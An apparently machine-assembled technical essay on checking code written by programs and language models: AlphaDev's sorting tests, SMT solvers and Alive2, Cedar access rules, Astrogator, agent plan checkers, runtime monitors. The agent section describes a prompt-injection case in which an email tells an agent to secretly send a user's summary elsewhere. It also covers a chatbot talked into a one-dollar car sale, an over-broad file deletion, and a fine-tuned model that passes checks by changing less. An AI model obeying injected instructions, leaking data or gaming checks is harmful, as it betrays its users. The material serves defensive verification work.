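| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | 75 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 | 541 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 | 17 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 | 92 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 | 633 |

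DeepMind translated the fixed-length routines into C++, and the LLVM compiler project accepted them into its standard library. The routines made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. For five items, DeepMind chose a 43-instruction version because it led to more efficient C++. A compiler generates new machine instructions from that C++ code, so the tests of the original routine apply to the library only if both the translation and the compiler are correct.

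### Why 13 tests are enough

AlphaDev's correctness test for sorting three items used 13 of the 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) possible lists of three 32-bit numbers, one for each way three numbers can be ordered, counting ties. Six of these orderings have three different numbers. Another six have exactly two equal numbers, because there are three ways to choose the pair and it can be smaller or larger than the remaining number. In the last, all three are equal.

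Suppose the routine sorts the test list (2, 1, 2) correctly, and we want to know what it does with (40, −7, 40). We can turn the first list into the second by replacing each 1 with −7 and each 2 with 40. If we run the routine on both lists side by side, this replacement also turns the register contents of the first run into those of the second at every step:

- It does so at the start.
- Copying a value preserves the correspondence.
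- A comparison has the same result in both runs, because the replacement keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal. Any conditional copy or jump that depends on the comparison therefore does the same thing in both runs.

The first run ends with (1, 2, 2), so the second ends with (−7, 40, 40). One test covers every list with the same ordering, and the 13 tests together cover all lists.

The argument assumes that the routine never reads a value that an earlier program left in a register, since that value would be an additional input. AlphaDev's rules forbade reading a register before the routine had written to it.

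The tests also have to include ties. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, tested only lists of distinct numbers, six for three items, on the grounds that the order of equal items doesn't matter. This is true of the output, but a routine can still lose a value when two are equal. For example, this code for two numbers in A and B uses a spare register S that starts at 0:

```
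compare A with B
if A was less:     S = A
if A was greater:  S = B
if A was greater:  B = A
A = S
```

It sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly. Given (5, 5), it skips both copies into S and returns (0, 5). Ullrich and Hack's printed example, an 11-instruction routine for three numbers, handles ties correctly, but their test doesn't guarantee this.

A sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers, so four items need only 16 tests instead of 75. This *zero-one principle* fails when comparing and copying are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of zeros and ones but turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4). They then proved that the principle holds if conditional copies meet an extra condition, which a checker can test using only zeros and ones. With this restriction, eight items need 256 tests instead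 of 545,835. A variant of AlphaDev used the restriction to save three instructions when sorting six items, two for seven and one for eight.

A single arithmetic instruction can break the ordering argument. Suppose a routine decides which of two 32-bit numbers is smaller by subtracting the second from the first and checking whether the result is negative. This works for all 13 orderings of small numbers. But if the numbers are 2,000,000,000 and −2,000,000,000, their difference of 4,000,000,000 doesn't fit in 32 bits and wraps around to −294,967,296, so the routine treats the first number as smaller. The proof fails because replacing 1 and 2 with other numbers does not replace their difference in the same way. A constant has a similar effect, since a routine that skips sorting when the first number exceeds 100 passes every test that uses only 1, 2 and 3.

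AlphaDev also produced code that this argument does not cover. One task was to decode *VarInts*, a format that stores small integers in fewer bytes. The decoder it found uses addition. During training, the correctness test used 80 inputs covering common uses. The decoder reads up to five bytes, which have 2^40 possible values. At a billion runs per second, a computer could test them all in about 18 minutes.

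### Searching every program of a given length

To prove that no shorter routine exists, a search has to cover programs as well as inputs. In 1987 Alexia Massalin described a *superoptimizer*, a program that goes through instruction sequences in order of length until it finds one that computes a given function. Its best-known result computes the sign of a number x without any jumps. D starts as x, and the answer (−1, 0 or 1) ends up in E:

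```
D = D + D             (carry is 1 if x was negative)
E = E - E - carry     (E is -1 if x was negative, otherwise 0)
D = 0 - D - carry     (carry is 1 unless x was 0)
E = E + E + carry
```

Massalin's superoptimizer ran each candidate on a few test inputs, which quickly eliminated nearly all the wrong ones, and Massalin inspected the remaining candidates by hand. This code is all arithmetic, so the ordering argument doesn't apply to it. But the input x has only 32 bits, so a modern computer can test every value.

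Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Their search had to cover roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even after pruning. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs, one with 14 instructions and a loop, and one with 15 instructions and no jumps. The second combines the results of three comparisons into a number from −4 to 3, then uses it as an index into a table that gives each value's position. Its arithmetic uses only the comparison results, so its behaviour still depends only on the order of the values. The claimed minimum can therefore hold only for the instructions that AlphaDev was allowed to use, a limit that Mankowitz and colleagues don't mention when they state the claim.

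Neri's 15-instruction program also has a flaw that the 13 tests miss if they use only positive numbers. It reads the processor's carry flag, which gives the result of comparing two *unsigned* numbers, but its C++ declaration uses signed numbers. In unsigned arithmetic the bits of −1 mean 4,294,967,295, so the program turns (1, −1, 2) into (1, 2, −1). The ordering argument is still valid, but it proves that the program sorts by unsigned order. As a routine for unsigned numbers, the program remains a counterexample to the claimed minimum.

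Ullrich and Hack explicitly limit their programs to four instructions: copy, compare, copy if less and copy if greater. The programs omit loading the numbers from memory and storing them again, which takes six instructions for three items and eight for four. With one spare register, there are 64 possible instructions for three items, and so 64^11, or about 7 × 10^19, programs of length 11. For four items, there are 100 possible instructions and 10^38 programs of length 19.

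The search builds programs one instruction at a time and records what each unfinished program does to every permutation of the input. If two unfinished programs of the same length leave the same register contents for all permutations, any continuation will have the same effect on both, so the search keeps only one. It also drops a program that has overwritten the last copy of one of the input numbers. It computes in advance the minimum number of instructions needed to sort each permutation on its own, and drops a program that has too few instructions left for at least one of them. None of these steps can discard every shortest solution.

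For three items, the search found 5,602 programs of the minimum length, 11. Many differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers. For four items, it ran for two weeks on a notebook computer and found no program of length 19, though programs of length 20 exist. Adding the loads and stores brings the totals to 17 and 28 instructions, the same as AlphaDev's results. This lower bound holds even though the search didn't test lists with ties, because a program that sorts all lists must also sort those without ties.

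With more aggressive pruning that may discard some solutions, their search found a routine for three items in 97 milliseconds and one for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev took about six minutes and 17.5 hours, respectively, on much more powerful hardware. Ullrich and Hack also gave a constraint solver only some of the permutations for four items. It produced programs after 23 minutes, but every one it found before the time limit was wrong.

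### Checking a rewrite with a solver

Most code does arithmetic, so checkers need a method that doesn't rely on ordering. The obvious way to average two unsigned numbers, rounding down, is (x + y) / 2, but with 8 bits it fails for 200 and 100. Their sum of 300 exceeds the largest 8-bit number, 255, so it wraps around to 44, and the result is 22 instead of 150. Overflow gives a wrong result for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, just under half.

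The following version avoids the problem:

(x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1)

AND keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers, XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one, and `>> 1` halves a number by shifting its bits one place to the right. For 200 and 100, AND gives 64 and XOR gives 172, so the result is 64 + 86 = 150. A bit that is 1 in both numbers counts twice in their sum, so x + y equals twice (x AND y) plus (x XOR y). Halving each part before adding gives the average without computing x + y. A short loop can confirm this for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

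With 64 bits there are 2^128 pairs, and trying a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A checker can instead give an SMT solver the following formula, which asks for a pair on which the code is wrong:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 64))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 64))

(define-fun correct () (_ BitVec 65)
  (bvlshr (bvadd ((_ zero_extend 1) x)
                 ((_ zero_extend 1) y))
          (_ bv1 65)))

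(define-fun code () (_ BitVec 64)
  (bvadd (bvand x y)
         (bvlshr (bvxor x y) (_ bv1 64))))

(assert (distinct correct ((_ zero_extend 1) code)))
(check-sat)
```

The first definition is the specification, which adds an extra bit to both numbers so that their sum always fits, then halves the sum. The second is the code under test. The last two lines make the solver search for a pair of inputs on which the two definitions differ. It returns `unsat`, meaning that no such pair exists. If we replace the second definition with the naive average, the solver returns `sat` and can provide a counterexample such as x = y = 2^63, for which the code returns 0.

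Solvers often translate such a formula into one about single bits. Each number becomes 64 true-or-false variables, and addition becomes column addition in binary. A bit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the incoming carry are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The solver sets some bits and derives others from them. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination. A rule that involves only 10 of the 128 input bits excludes 2^118 pairs of inputs. The problem is still coNP-complete, and multiplication in particular often makes solvers run out of time.

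Alive2, a tool that Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented in 2021, applies this method to LLVM, the compiler framework behind many C, C++ and Rust compilers. LLVM translates a program into an intermediate language, then improves it in small steps. Many of these are *peephole optimizations*, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient one. Alive2 takes the code from before and after a step and builds a formula whose solutions are inputs on which the new code does something the old code doesn't allow.

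This relation is called *refinement*, and it works in only one direction. In C, for example, signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler can assume it never happens and replace `x + 1 > x` with "true" for a signed x. The reverse replacement is wrong because it introduces undefined behaviour for the largest x, where the old code had a definite result.

Alive2 uses the old code as its specification. If the old code is the naive average, with an addition that wraps around, the specified result for 200 and 100 is 22, so Alive2 would reject the improved version, which returns 150. However, LLVM lets a programmer or compiler mark an addition as never wrapping around. With this mark, the old code has no defined result for 200 and 100, so Alive2 would accept the improved version.

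### Rewrites proposed by language models

A language model can suggest a rewrite that nobody has programmed into the compiler, and a checker can then accept or reject it regardless of how the model produced it. In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to look for peephole optimizations that LLVM lacks. They found 62, of which 28 have been confirmed and another 13 had already been fixed in LLVM. A correct rewrite is useful to a compiler only if it is new and the compiler's maintainers want it.

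Models may be unable to use a verifier's counterexamples to correct a rejected optimization. Slides from a talk published by LLVM (2025) describe Iago, a tool that asks models for peephole optimizations. The models kept making the same mistakes in LLVM's language, such as defining a value twice or using the wrong type. Iago could correct these automatically or send the parser's error message back to the model. The speakers also tried sending back Alive2's counterexamples, and reported that this "does not work, at all". This result comes from one tool and the models of 2025, so newer models may do better. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the verifier's verdicts as a reward while training the model.

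Training a model against a checker can lead it to make fewer changes. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned a model to imitate Wyvern, a tool that delays computing a function's arguments until they are needed. According to the paper, Alive2 confirmed that the model's changes were correct. But the model made fewer changes than Wyvern, and the resulting programs took nearly twice as long to run on average, although 9.8% of them were faster. A model that changes nothing would also pass every check, so the share of correct rewrites has to be considered alongside their speed.

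Larger rewrites leave more cases undecided. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) asked a model to *vectorize* loops, or rewrite them so that one instruction processes several array elements, typically eight 32-bit numbers. The system first ran the old and new code on test data and compared checksums of the results. If the checksums matched, Clang, LLVM's C compiler, translated both versions into LLVM's intermediate language, and Alive2 compared them. Because Clang handled the translation, the researchers didn't have to define each vector instruction for the solver, but the check relies on Clang translating these instructions correctly.

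Alive2 replaces a loop with its iterations written out one after another, up to a bound, so its verdict covers only runs within that bound. One iteration of a vectorized loop does the work of several iterations of the original, so the system must write out correspondingly more iterations of the original to compare the two. For nested loops, it can usually leave the outer loop unchanged, because only the inner one needs vectorizing.

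The system proved correct 38.2% of the vectorized programs in a standard benchmark. The other 61.8% include programs that the tests or Alive2 showed to be wrong and programs for which Alive2 reached no verdict. A compiler that must guarantee correctness has to discard them all. *LLM-Vectorizer* also gives an example that passed the checksum tests but that Alive2 then proved wrong. Such errors can arise when the original loop reads an array element only under some condition, while the vectorized version always reads eight elements. The extra reads may go past the end of the array, which may do no harm during a test but crash the program later.

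*Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that compilers miss many useful model-written optimizations because symbolic checking has limited and unreliable coverage. It proposes splitting verification between the compiler and the running program. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead relied on tests alone, using a benchmark of 8,072 programs. Its model passed 96.0% of the tests and produced code that ran 1.47 times as fast on average as the output of the GCC compiler at a high optimization setting. That pass rate is far higher than the share of vectorized loops that Alive2 proved correct, but a program that passes the tests can still fail on other inputs.

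### Word width belongs in the specification

The number of bits matters even for code with a single addition. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a blog post by a security company, describes asking three models to translate this C function into Python:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all produced a Python function that returns `n + 1`. A C `int` usually has 32 bits, so its largest value is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that is undefined. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models pointed out the difference.

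Trail of Bits treats this as a change in meaning, but whether it is an error depends on the specification. If the specification is the C standard, the translation is a correct refinement, because it agrees with the C function on every input for which C defines a result, and the standard allows anything for the one remaining input. If n were an *unsigned* 32-bit number, the translation would be wrong, because C defines the result of adding 1 to the largest unsigned value as 0. It could also be wrong for signed numbers if the original program relied on a compiler that wraps around on overflow. As Trail of Bits notes, nobody can tell from the C code alone which behaviour its developer intended.

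A specification can settle the question by stating the width and what happens at the limit: "n is a signed 32-bit number; return n + 1, except that 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648." A solver could then check the translation against this specification for all 2^32 inputs, and would find that the translation fails on exactly one.

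## Access rules, administration scripts and agent plans

The routines in the previous section compute values that a checker can compare with the right ones. Language models also write code that acts on other systems, such as rules about who may open a document, scripts that configure servers, and the tool calls an AI *agent* makes to carry out a task. Small languages exist for this work, each with a fixed set of actions. A checker for one of these languages needs a precise description of each action, but it doesn't have to handle everything a Python program could do.

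### Access rules in Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for access rules. When someone tries to do something in an application, the application sends Cedar's evaluator a request that names a *principal* (who is asking), an *action* and a *resource* (what the action applies to). The request can also include other data, such as the time. The application also supplies an *entity store* with the relevant facts about users, groups and resources. Each rule either permits or forbids certain requests, and the evaluator allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

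*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an access-rule language restricted so that a solver can analyze it. Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a rule never changes anything. A rule's condition can compare values, test whether a user belongs to a group, look for an element in a set and do simple arithmetic, multiplying only by constants. Most of these operations take constant time, and the rest take time proportional to the size of the data. Every evaluation therefore ends, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

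There are still infinitely many possible requests and stores, since a company can have any number of users and groups. But without loops, a rule of fixed length can refer to only a few entities, such as the principal, the resource and the resource's owner. A condition like "no group contains itself, directly or through other groups" can leave a solver searching forever if it is stated for all groups at once. Because a rule refers to so few entities, Cedar's translator can instead write a finite list of conditions about particular ones, which keeps the formula within a decidable class.

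Suppose a company asks a model for a rule that lets the readers and editors of a to-do list see it unless the list is archived. The model writes:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when {
    principal in resource.readers ||
    principal in resource.editors && !resource.archived
};
```

The symbols `||`, `&&` and `!` stand for "or", "and" and "not". In Cedar, as in most languages, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so the condition about archived lists applies only to editors. To check the rule, the company writes a second one as an upper limit on access:

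```
permit(principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when { !resource.archived };
```

As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, the analysis turns each set of rules into a formula and asks an SMT solver for a request and an entity store that one set allows and the other doesn't. Let R mean that the principal is one of the list's readers, E that the principal is one of its editors, and A that the list is archived. The generated rule allows a request to see the list if R ∨ (E ∧ ¬A) is true, and the limit allows it if ¬A is true. The solver therefore looks for values that satisfy

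(R ∨ (E ∧ ¬A)) ∧ A

If A is true, then E ∧ ¬A is false, so R has to be true. The analysis turns this solution into a concrete request:

```
principal:  User::"aaron"
action:     Action::"GetList"
resource:   List::"0"
store:      aaron belongs to Team::"1"
            the readers of List::"0" are Team::"1"
            List::"0" is archived
```

Aaron can see an archived list because he is one of its readers. If the model puts parentheses around the first two conditions, the formula becomes (R ∨ E) ∧ ¬A ∧ A, which has no solution.

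This comparison is a checker for the specification "grants nothing beyond the limit". It is sound, so if the solver finds no request beyond the limit, none exists, however many users, groups and lists the company has. It is also complete, so the evaluator would allow every request it returns. Since the formulas are decidable, the solver always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Cedar thus has all three properties that Rice's theorem rules out together for a Turing-complete language. Translating and solving a question about the example applications of Cutler and colleagues took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

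A rule that grants nothing stays within any limit, so the company also has to check for rules that grant too little. Cutler and colleagues give an example in which someone rewrites a set of rules that stops interns from creating lists. The solver finds that an intern named Aaron could see which lists he owned under the old rules but can't under the new ones. The rewritten rule blocks interns from both creating lists and seeing which ones they own, and restricting it to creating lists fixes the problem.

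The guarantee applies to rules that pass Cedar's validator, which checks them against a description of the application's data. Validation also matters when the rules are in use because, according to *How We Built Cedar*, the evaluator ignores any rule that causes an error, for example by looking up an attribute that doesn't exist. If it ignores a "forbid" rule, it may allow a request that the rule's author wanted to block. Cutler and colleagues proved Cedar's main properties in Lean for a mathematical model of the language. Companies run a separate evaluator written in Rust, which the researchers tested against the model on random inputs but did not prove equivalent to it.

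Amazon now also uses Cedar to control agents. In December 2025 it announced Policy, a part of its agent platform Bedrock AgentCore. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns each tool call into a Cedar request, with the tool as the action and the call's arguments as additional data. It blocks the call unless the rules allow it. For example, a rule might allow an agent to issue refunds only below $200. The service can also use a model to draft rules from a description in English, so a parenthesis the model misplaces could change what an agent is allowed to do.

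### Ansible scripts and Astrogator

System administrators use Ansible to configure many servers at once. An Ansible script, or *playbook*, lists tasks such as installing a package or copying a file. A central machine called the *controller* carries out these tasks on remote machines. Each task calls a *module*, a library function for one kind of change.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a tool that checks playbooks written by language models. The errors it has to catch are easy to overlook. For example, to set an environment variable called `key`, a playbook should replace the line in a settings file that begins with `key=`. Some generated playbooks searched for `key` without the equals sign, so they could overwrite a variable called `keys`.

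A user who can't read Ansible needs some other way to confirm what the playbook should do, and plain English is too ambiguous. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could refer to two places on the remote machine, or to a transfer between the controller and the remote machine in either direction. The researchers had the first meaning in mind, but all six models they tried only wrote playbooks that copied from the controller to the remote machine. Astrogator therefore has a *query language* that reads like English but has an exact meaning. This is one of its queries:

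```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

After the user reads and confirms the query, Astrogator checks the playbook against it. Queries leave out technical details that the user may not know. To install the Python package numpy, for example, the user only confirms "install numpy". A *knowledge base* that the researchers compiled by hand then supplies Debian's name for the package, `python3-numpy`. They also had to write a formal description of each module's effects, because Ansible's documentation is informal and the modules' own code is too detailed. The knowledge base and the descriptions are part of the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable.

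Astrogator translates the query and the playbook into a common notation, the *State Calculus*, whose programs read and change facts about a machine, such as whether a file exists and who owns it. A *symbolic interpreter* then runs both programs without knowing the machine's initial state. When a program reads an unknown value, such as the name of the operating system, the interpreter uses a placeholder for it. When a program tests whether an unknown file exists, the interpreter follows both possibilities and records the assumption behind each. For the query "create this file if it doesn't exist", it produces two cases:

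- If the file is missing, the program creates it.
- If the file exists, the program changes nothing.

For each case of the query, Astrogator looks for a case of the playbook that has compatible assumptions and makes at least the same changes. It compares changes rather than the machine's final state, because otherwise a playbook that only confirmed a file was already there could pass as one that creates it. Astrogator handles loops less precisely. If the contents of a list are unknown, the interpreter runs the loop's body once, with a single placeholder for all the items. The researchers consider this adequate for Ansible, whose loops are simple, but doubt that it would work as well for other languages.

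A playbook may also make changes and assumptions that the query doesn't mention. For example, to copy a code repository with git, one playbook might first install git and another might assume it is already installed. Either could be what the user wants, so Astrogator can list these changes and assumptions for the user to approve.

The evaluation used 21 tasks and six models, five of them small open models and the sixth GPT-4. Each model wrote ten playbooks per task, 1,260 in total. The researchers wrote the queries by hand and judged nearly all the playbooks by running them on virtual machines with up to three versions of Linux. Only 334 playbooks were correct. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones, but a few tasks account for much of this result:

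| Tasks | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted | Incorrect, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a directory; delete a directory | 111 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Copy a file on the remote machine | 0 | 0 | 49 | 11 |
| The other 18 tasks | 166 | 57 | 16 | 841 |
| Total | 277 | 57 | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator accepted 49 of the 60 playbooks for copying a file, although none of the 60 was correct. The 49 copied the file from the controller, and Astrogator assumed that the controller had a file with the right contents. Astrogator accepted 70 incorrect playbooks in total, and 61 of them would have worked under some assumption that was false on the test machines. It can report these assumptions, but nobody reviewed them during the evaluation, and every playbook that matched its query counted as accepted. The 92% therefore describes the tool without its final step, the review of assumptions,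 and a user who read them might have rejected many of the 61.

Another seven accepted playbooks either overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, or restarted a machine whether or not it needed a restart. Astrogator treated these extra actions as harmless. The researchers suggest fixing this by reading "if the file doesn't exist, create it" as also meaning "otherwise, leave it alone".

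Most of the false rejections occurred because the knowledge base gives only one answer to each question. For example, its answer to one question was the line `LC_ALL=C`, so Astrogator rejected playbooks that used the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. Astrogator also rejects every playbook that contains a shell command, including nine correct ones. A shell command can start any program, so its effect can't be predicted from a description of Ansible's modules alone.

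### Agent plans that a checker reads first

An agent usually chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the data the agent reads. Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can fetch and send mail. Its user, Michelle, asks for a summary of her messages, but one of them contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address without telling her. The agent follows these instructions, and Michelle sees only an ordinary summary.

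Meijer, a programming-language designer, proposes that the model write a complete plan before any tool runs:

```
1. emails  = fetch_mail()
2. summary = summarize(emails)
3. return summary
```

The model writes this plan before it has seen any messages, so nothing in them can add a step. A malicious message can still distort the summary, since the `summarize` tool is itself a language model. The user or a tool's description can also lead the model to include a harmful step from the start:

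```
1. emails  = fetch_mail()
2. summary = summarize(emails)
3. send_email(to: outside address, body: summary)
4. return summary
```

A checker therefore compares the plan with formal rules before the plan runs. One rule could be that no data from `fetch_mail` may reach the body of a message to an address outside the company. The checker rejects the plan because `emails` comes from `fetch_mail`, the plan computes `summary` from `emails`, and `summary` is the body of the message in step 3.

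Rules can also concern business decisions. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) discusses a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for one dollar. In Meijer's system, a plan for such a sale defines a set of deals, each made up of a customer, a model of car and a price. The dealer's rules define the set of acceptable deals. An SMT solver looks for a deal that is in the plan's set but not in the acceptable set, such as a car for one dollar, and the plan passes if there isn't one. If the plan fails, the agent writes another, which takes little effort.

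Meijer expresses both plans and rules as *Horn clauses*, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". He prefers Horn clauses to Lean because a solver can check them without human guidance. This works only for a restricted form of Horn clause, because if clauses can refer to themselves, which has the same effect as a loop, it is undecidable in general whether one set of clauses is contained in another.

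In another example from *Guardians of the Agents*, an agent has to delete the files `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The specification requires only that neither file exists afterwards. The model writes a one-step plan, `delete_file("*.txt")`, which meets the specification but deletes every text file in the directory. To fix this, Meijer adds a *frame condition*, which states what an operation must leave unchanged, to the description of the `delete_file` tool. His condition is that files that don't match the pattern stay as they were, and he concludes that the checker would now reject the plan.

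This addition is not enough, because the plan still removes both files and its specification still doesn't protect any others. The plan's specification also needs a frame condition saying that every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` stays unchanged. The checker would then reject `*.txt`, since the directory might contain a third text file. The tool's frame condition is also necessary, because without it the checker couldn't rule out that `delete_file("foo.txt")` removes other files too, so it would reject even a correct plan.

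Neither the article nor the talk reports an evaluation. Meijer says that nobody has formally measured how writing a plan in advance affects an agent's performance, although he expects it to help. Some requests don't suit a fixed plan. If the user asks the agent to follow the steps in an attached document, the model can't write a plan until it has read the document, so the document's author can influence the plan. The check is still useful, but it becomes the only protection against injected instructions. In a later talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) outlines a version in which the agent attaches a machine-checkable proof of safety to each plan.

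### When combinations of safe operations are safe

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole AI systems. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether its outputs always meet a given standard. They therefore propose building systems from a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Every finite combination of these components then has the property, and there are infinitely many such combinations.

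Melo and colleagues use halting as their main example. A typical neural network layer performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. But an agent that calls a language model in a loop until the model produces a stop signal may run forever, even if each call finishes. To prevent this, they suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

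Melo and colleagues also claim that once an AI system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if its inputs are limited too, as the loop programs described earlier show. The neural networks in the example take inputs of exactly L bits, so a checker could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs. Decidability makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned with human goals, but they note that it doesn't make the system aligned.

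If two operations each halt, running one after the other also halts, but the same reasoning fails for other properties. For example, an agent may be able to read files and send messages. Reading a private file doesn't leak it, and neither does sending a message that contains only what the user typed. But if the agent reads the file and then sends its contents, the file leaks. Access rules that apply to each call separately, such as Cedar's, don't account for this unless the application includes information about earlier calls in each request.

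The two proofs showed only that each operation is safe on its own, and not that it preserves safety after other operations have run. An *invariant* is a condition on the state that every operation preserves, so if it holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. If an invariant holds at the start, it holds after any number of operations in any order, even in an endless loop. "Nothing private has left the machine" is not an invariant here, because sending a message can violate it if the agent's memory already contains private text. It becomes part of one if the system keeps track of what the agent has read:

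```
read(file):  copy the contents of the file into memory
             if the file is private:  tainted = true

send(text):  if tainted:  refuse
             otherwise:   send the text
```

The invariant is now that nothing private has left the machine and that `tainted` is true whenever the memory contains anything private. `read` preserves both parts because it sends nothing and sets `tainted` whenever it copies a private file. `send` preserves both because it sends a message only when `tainted` is false, which means the memory contains nothing private. These two short proofs, one for each operation, cover every possible plan. The drawback is false rejections, since an agent that has read one private file can no longer even confirm a meeting.

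A checker can verify more about a plan if each operation has a *precondition*, which must be true before it runs, and a *postcondition*, which is guaranteed to be true afterwards. Tony Hoare published the rule for combining them in 1969. If A leads from condition P to condition Q, and B leads from Q to R, then running A and then B leads from P to R. For example, `send` might require a text without account numbers, and `redact` might guarantee to return one. A plan that reads a file, redacts it and sends the result then passes, while a plan that skips `redact` fails because `read` has no such postcondition. A checker can examine each step separately, but if step 5 relies on a condition that step 1 established, the checker also needs frame conditions, which specify what steps 2 to 4 leave unchanged.

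Sometimes the descriptions of the individual operations aren't enough to check a specification. Suppose an agent may spend at most $500 in total, and the payment tool accepts any payment up to $200. Three payments of $200 are each allowed, but together they come to $600. The designer can turn the specification into an invariant by adding a running total to the state and making the tool refuse any payment that would take the total over $500. Otherwise, the checker has to examine the whole plan. If the plan has no loops, the checker can build a single formula for it, as for loop-free code. Ten yes-or-no branches give up to 1,024 paths, which an SMT solver can consider together.

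Leaks can also occur without any text passing from one step to the next:

```
1. salary = read("salary.txt")
2. if salary > 50,000:  send("yes")
   otherwise:           send("no")
```

The message contains no data from the file, so a checker that only follows data from `read` to `send` finds no leak, yet the recipient learns whether the salary is above 50,000. To detect this, the checker has to compare two runs with different salaries and check whether their messages can differ. The `tainted` flag also prevents this leak, because it blocks every message once the agent has read the file.

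### Checking each action as it happens

The refusal in `send` happens while the agent is running, just as the operating system in the earlier example stops a script when it tries to delete a file. Such a *monitor* can also enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a private file, as long as it records whether the agent has read one.

A rule for a monitor is a set of finite forbidden traces. Once a trace is forbidden, it remains forbidden whatever the program does next. A monitor is *exact* if it stops the program just before its trace would become forbidden, and never at any other time. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden traces is decidable.

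If an algorithm decides which traces are forbidden, a monitor can be exact by running it on the trace so far plus the next action. Conversely, suppose that an exact monitor exists. To decide whether a given trace is forbidden, we give the monitor the first action, then the first two, and so on. The trace is forbidden if the monitor would stop the program at any point, and permitted otherwise. This procedure always ends because the trace is finite and the monitor always gives an answer. If the set of forbidden traces is undecidable, a monitor that lets no forbidden trace through must also block infinitely many permitted ones, much as filters on a model's output do.

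The rules on private files and on spending are both decidable, since checking the first takes one bit of memory and checking the second takes a running total. But as Amer and colleagues note, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only rules that a run breaks at some definite moment. "Every customer who pays eventually gets a receipt" is not such a rule, because however long a customer has waited, the receipt could still arrive. An exact monitor can't enforce the rule in the salary example either, because it observes only one run, and neither "yes" nor "no" is forbidden in itself.

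Meijer objects that monitors act too late. By the time the monitor in the mail example blocks the outgoing message, the agent has already fetched and processed private mail. This does no harm if the rules allow the agent to read that mail, because the leak would occur only when the message leaves. His objection is stronger for tasks that a block can leave half-finished, such as booking a trip, where the monitor may block the hotel booking after the agent has paid for the flight. A check of the whole plan would have found the problem before the agent spent anything. Meijer recommends checking the whole plan first and leaving to the monitor whatever the checker can't establish in advance.

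The theorem assumes that the monitor sees every action and can stop it. In practice, the program that passes the agent's calls to its tools has to check each call with the monitor, which makes this program part of the trusted base. Amer and colleagues also point to research on side channels, such as the time a computation takes, which can leak information without any action that a monitor would record.

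A tool that runs shell commands causes a more basic problem. If the monitor observes only the call to the tool, it has to determine from the text what a complete program will do, which is undecidable in general. The designer can remove the tool, as Astrogator in effect does by rejecting every playbook with a shell command, or place the monitor in the operating system, where it can observe each file and network operation the command performs. But at that level the monitor observes bytes going to a network address, and may be unable to distinguish a refund from a meeting request or a private file.

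## Programs loaded into the Linux kernel: the eBPF verifier

On Linux, software that monitors file and network operations is often written as *eBPF* programs, which run inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. eBPF (originally "extended Berkeley Packet Filter") lets an administrator add small programs to the kernel while the machine is running. Early programs only selected network packets, but newer ones also balance traffic between servers, record what other software does, and decide which process runs next.

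If an ordinary program writes to an invalid address, the kernel stops that program and the rest of the machine keeps running. The machine has no such protection from code inside the kernel, where a stray write can corrupt any data and an endless loop can freeze everything. eBPF programs run inside the kernel, so the kernel checks each one with the *eBPF verifier* before loading it and rejects any that fail.

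Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, list six properties that the verifier is meant to establish:

- The program accesses only memory that the kernel has made available to it.
- It uses each piece of data as the right type, so it never treats a plain number as an address.
- It releases every lock and other kernel resource that it acquires.
- It stops.
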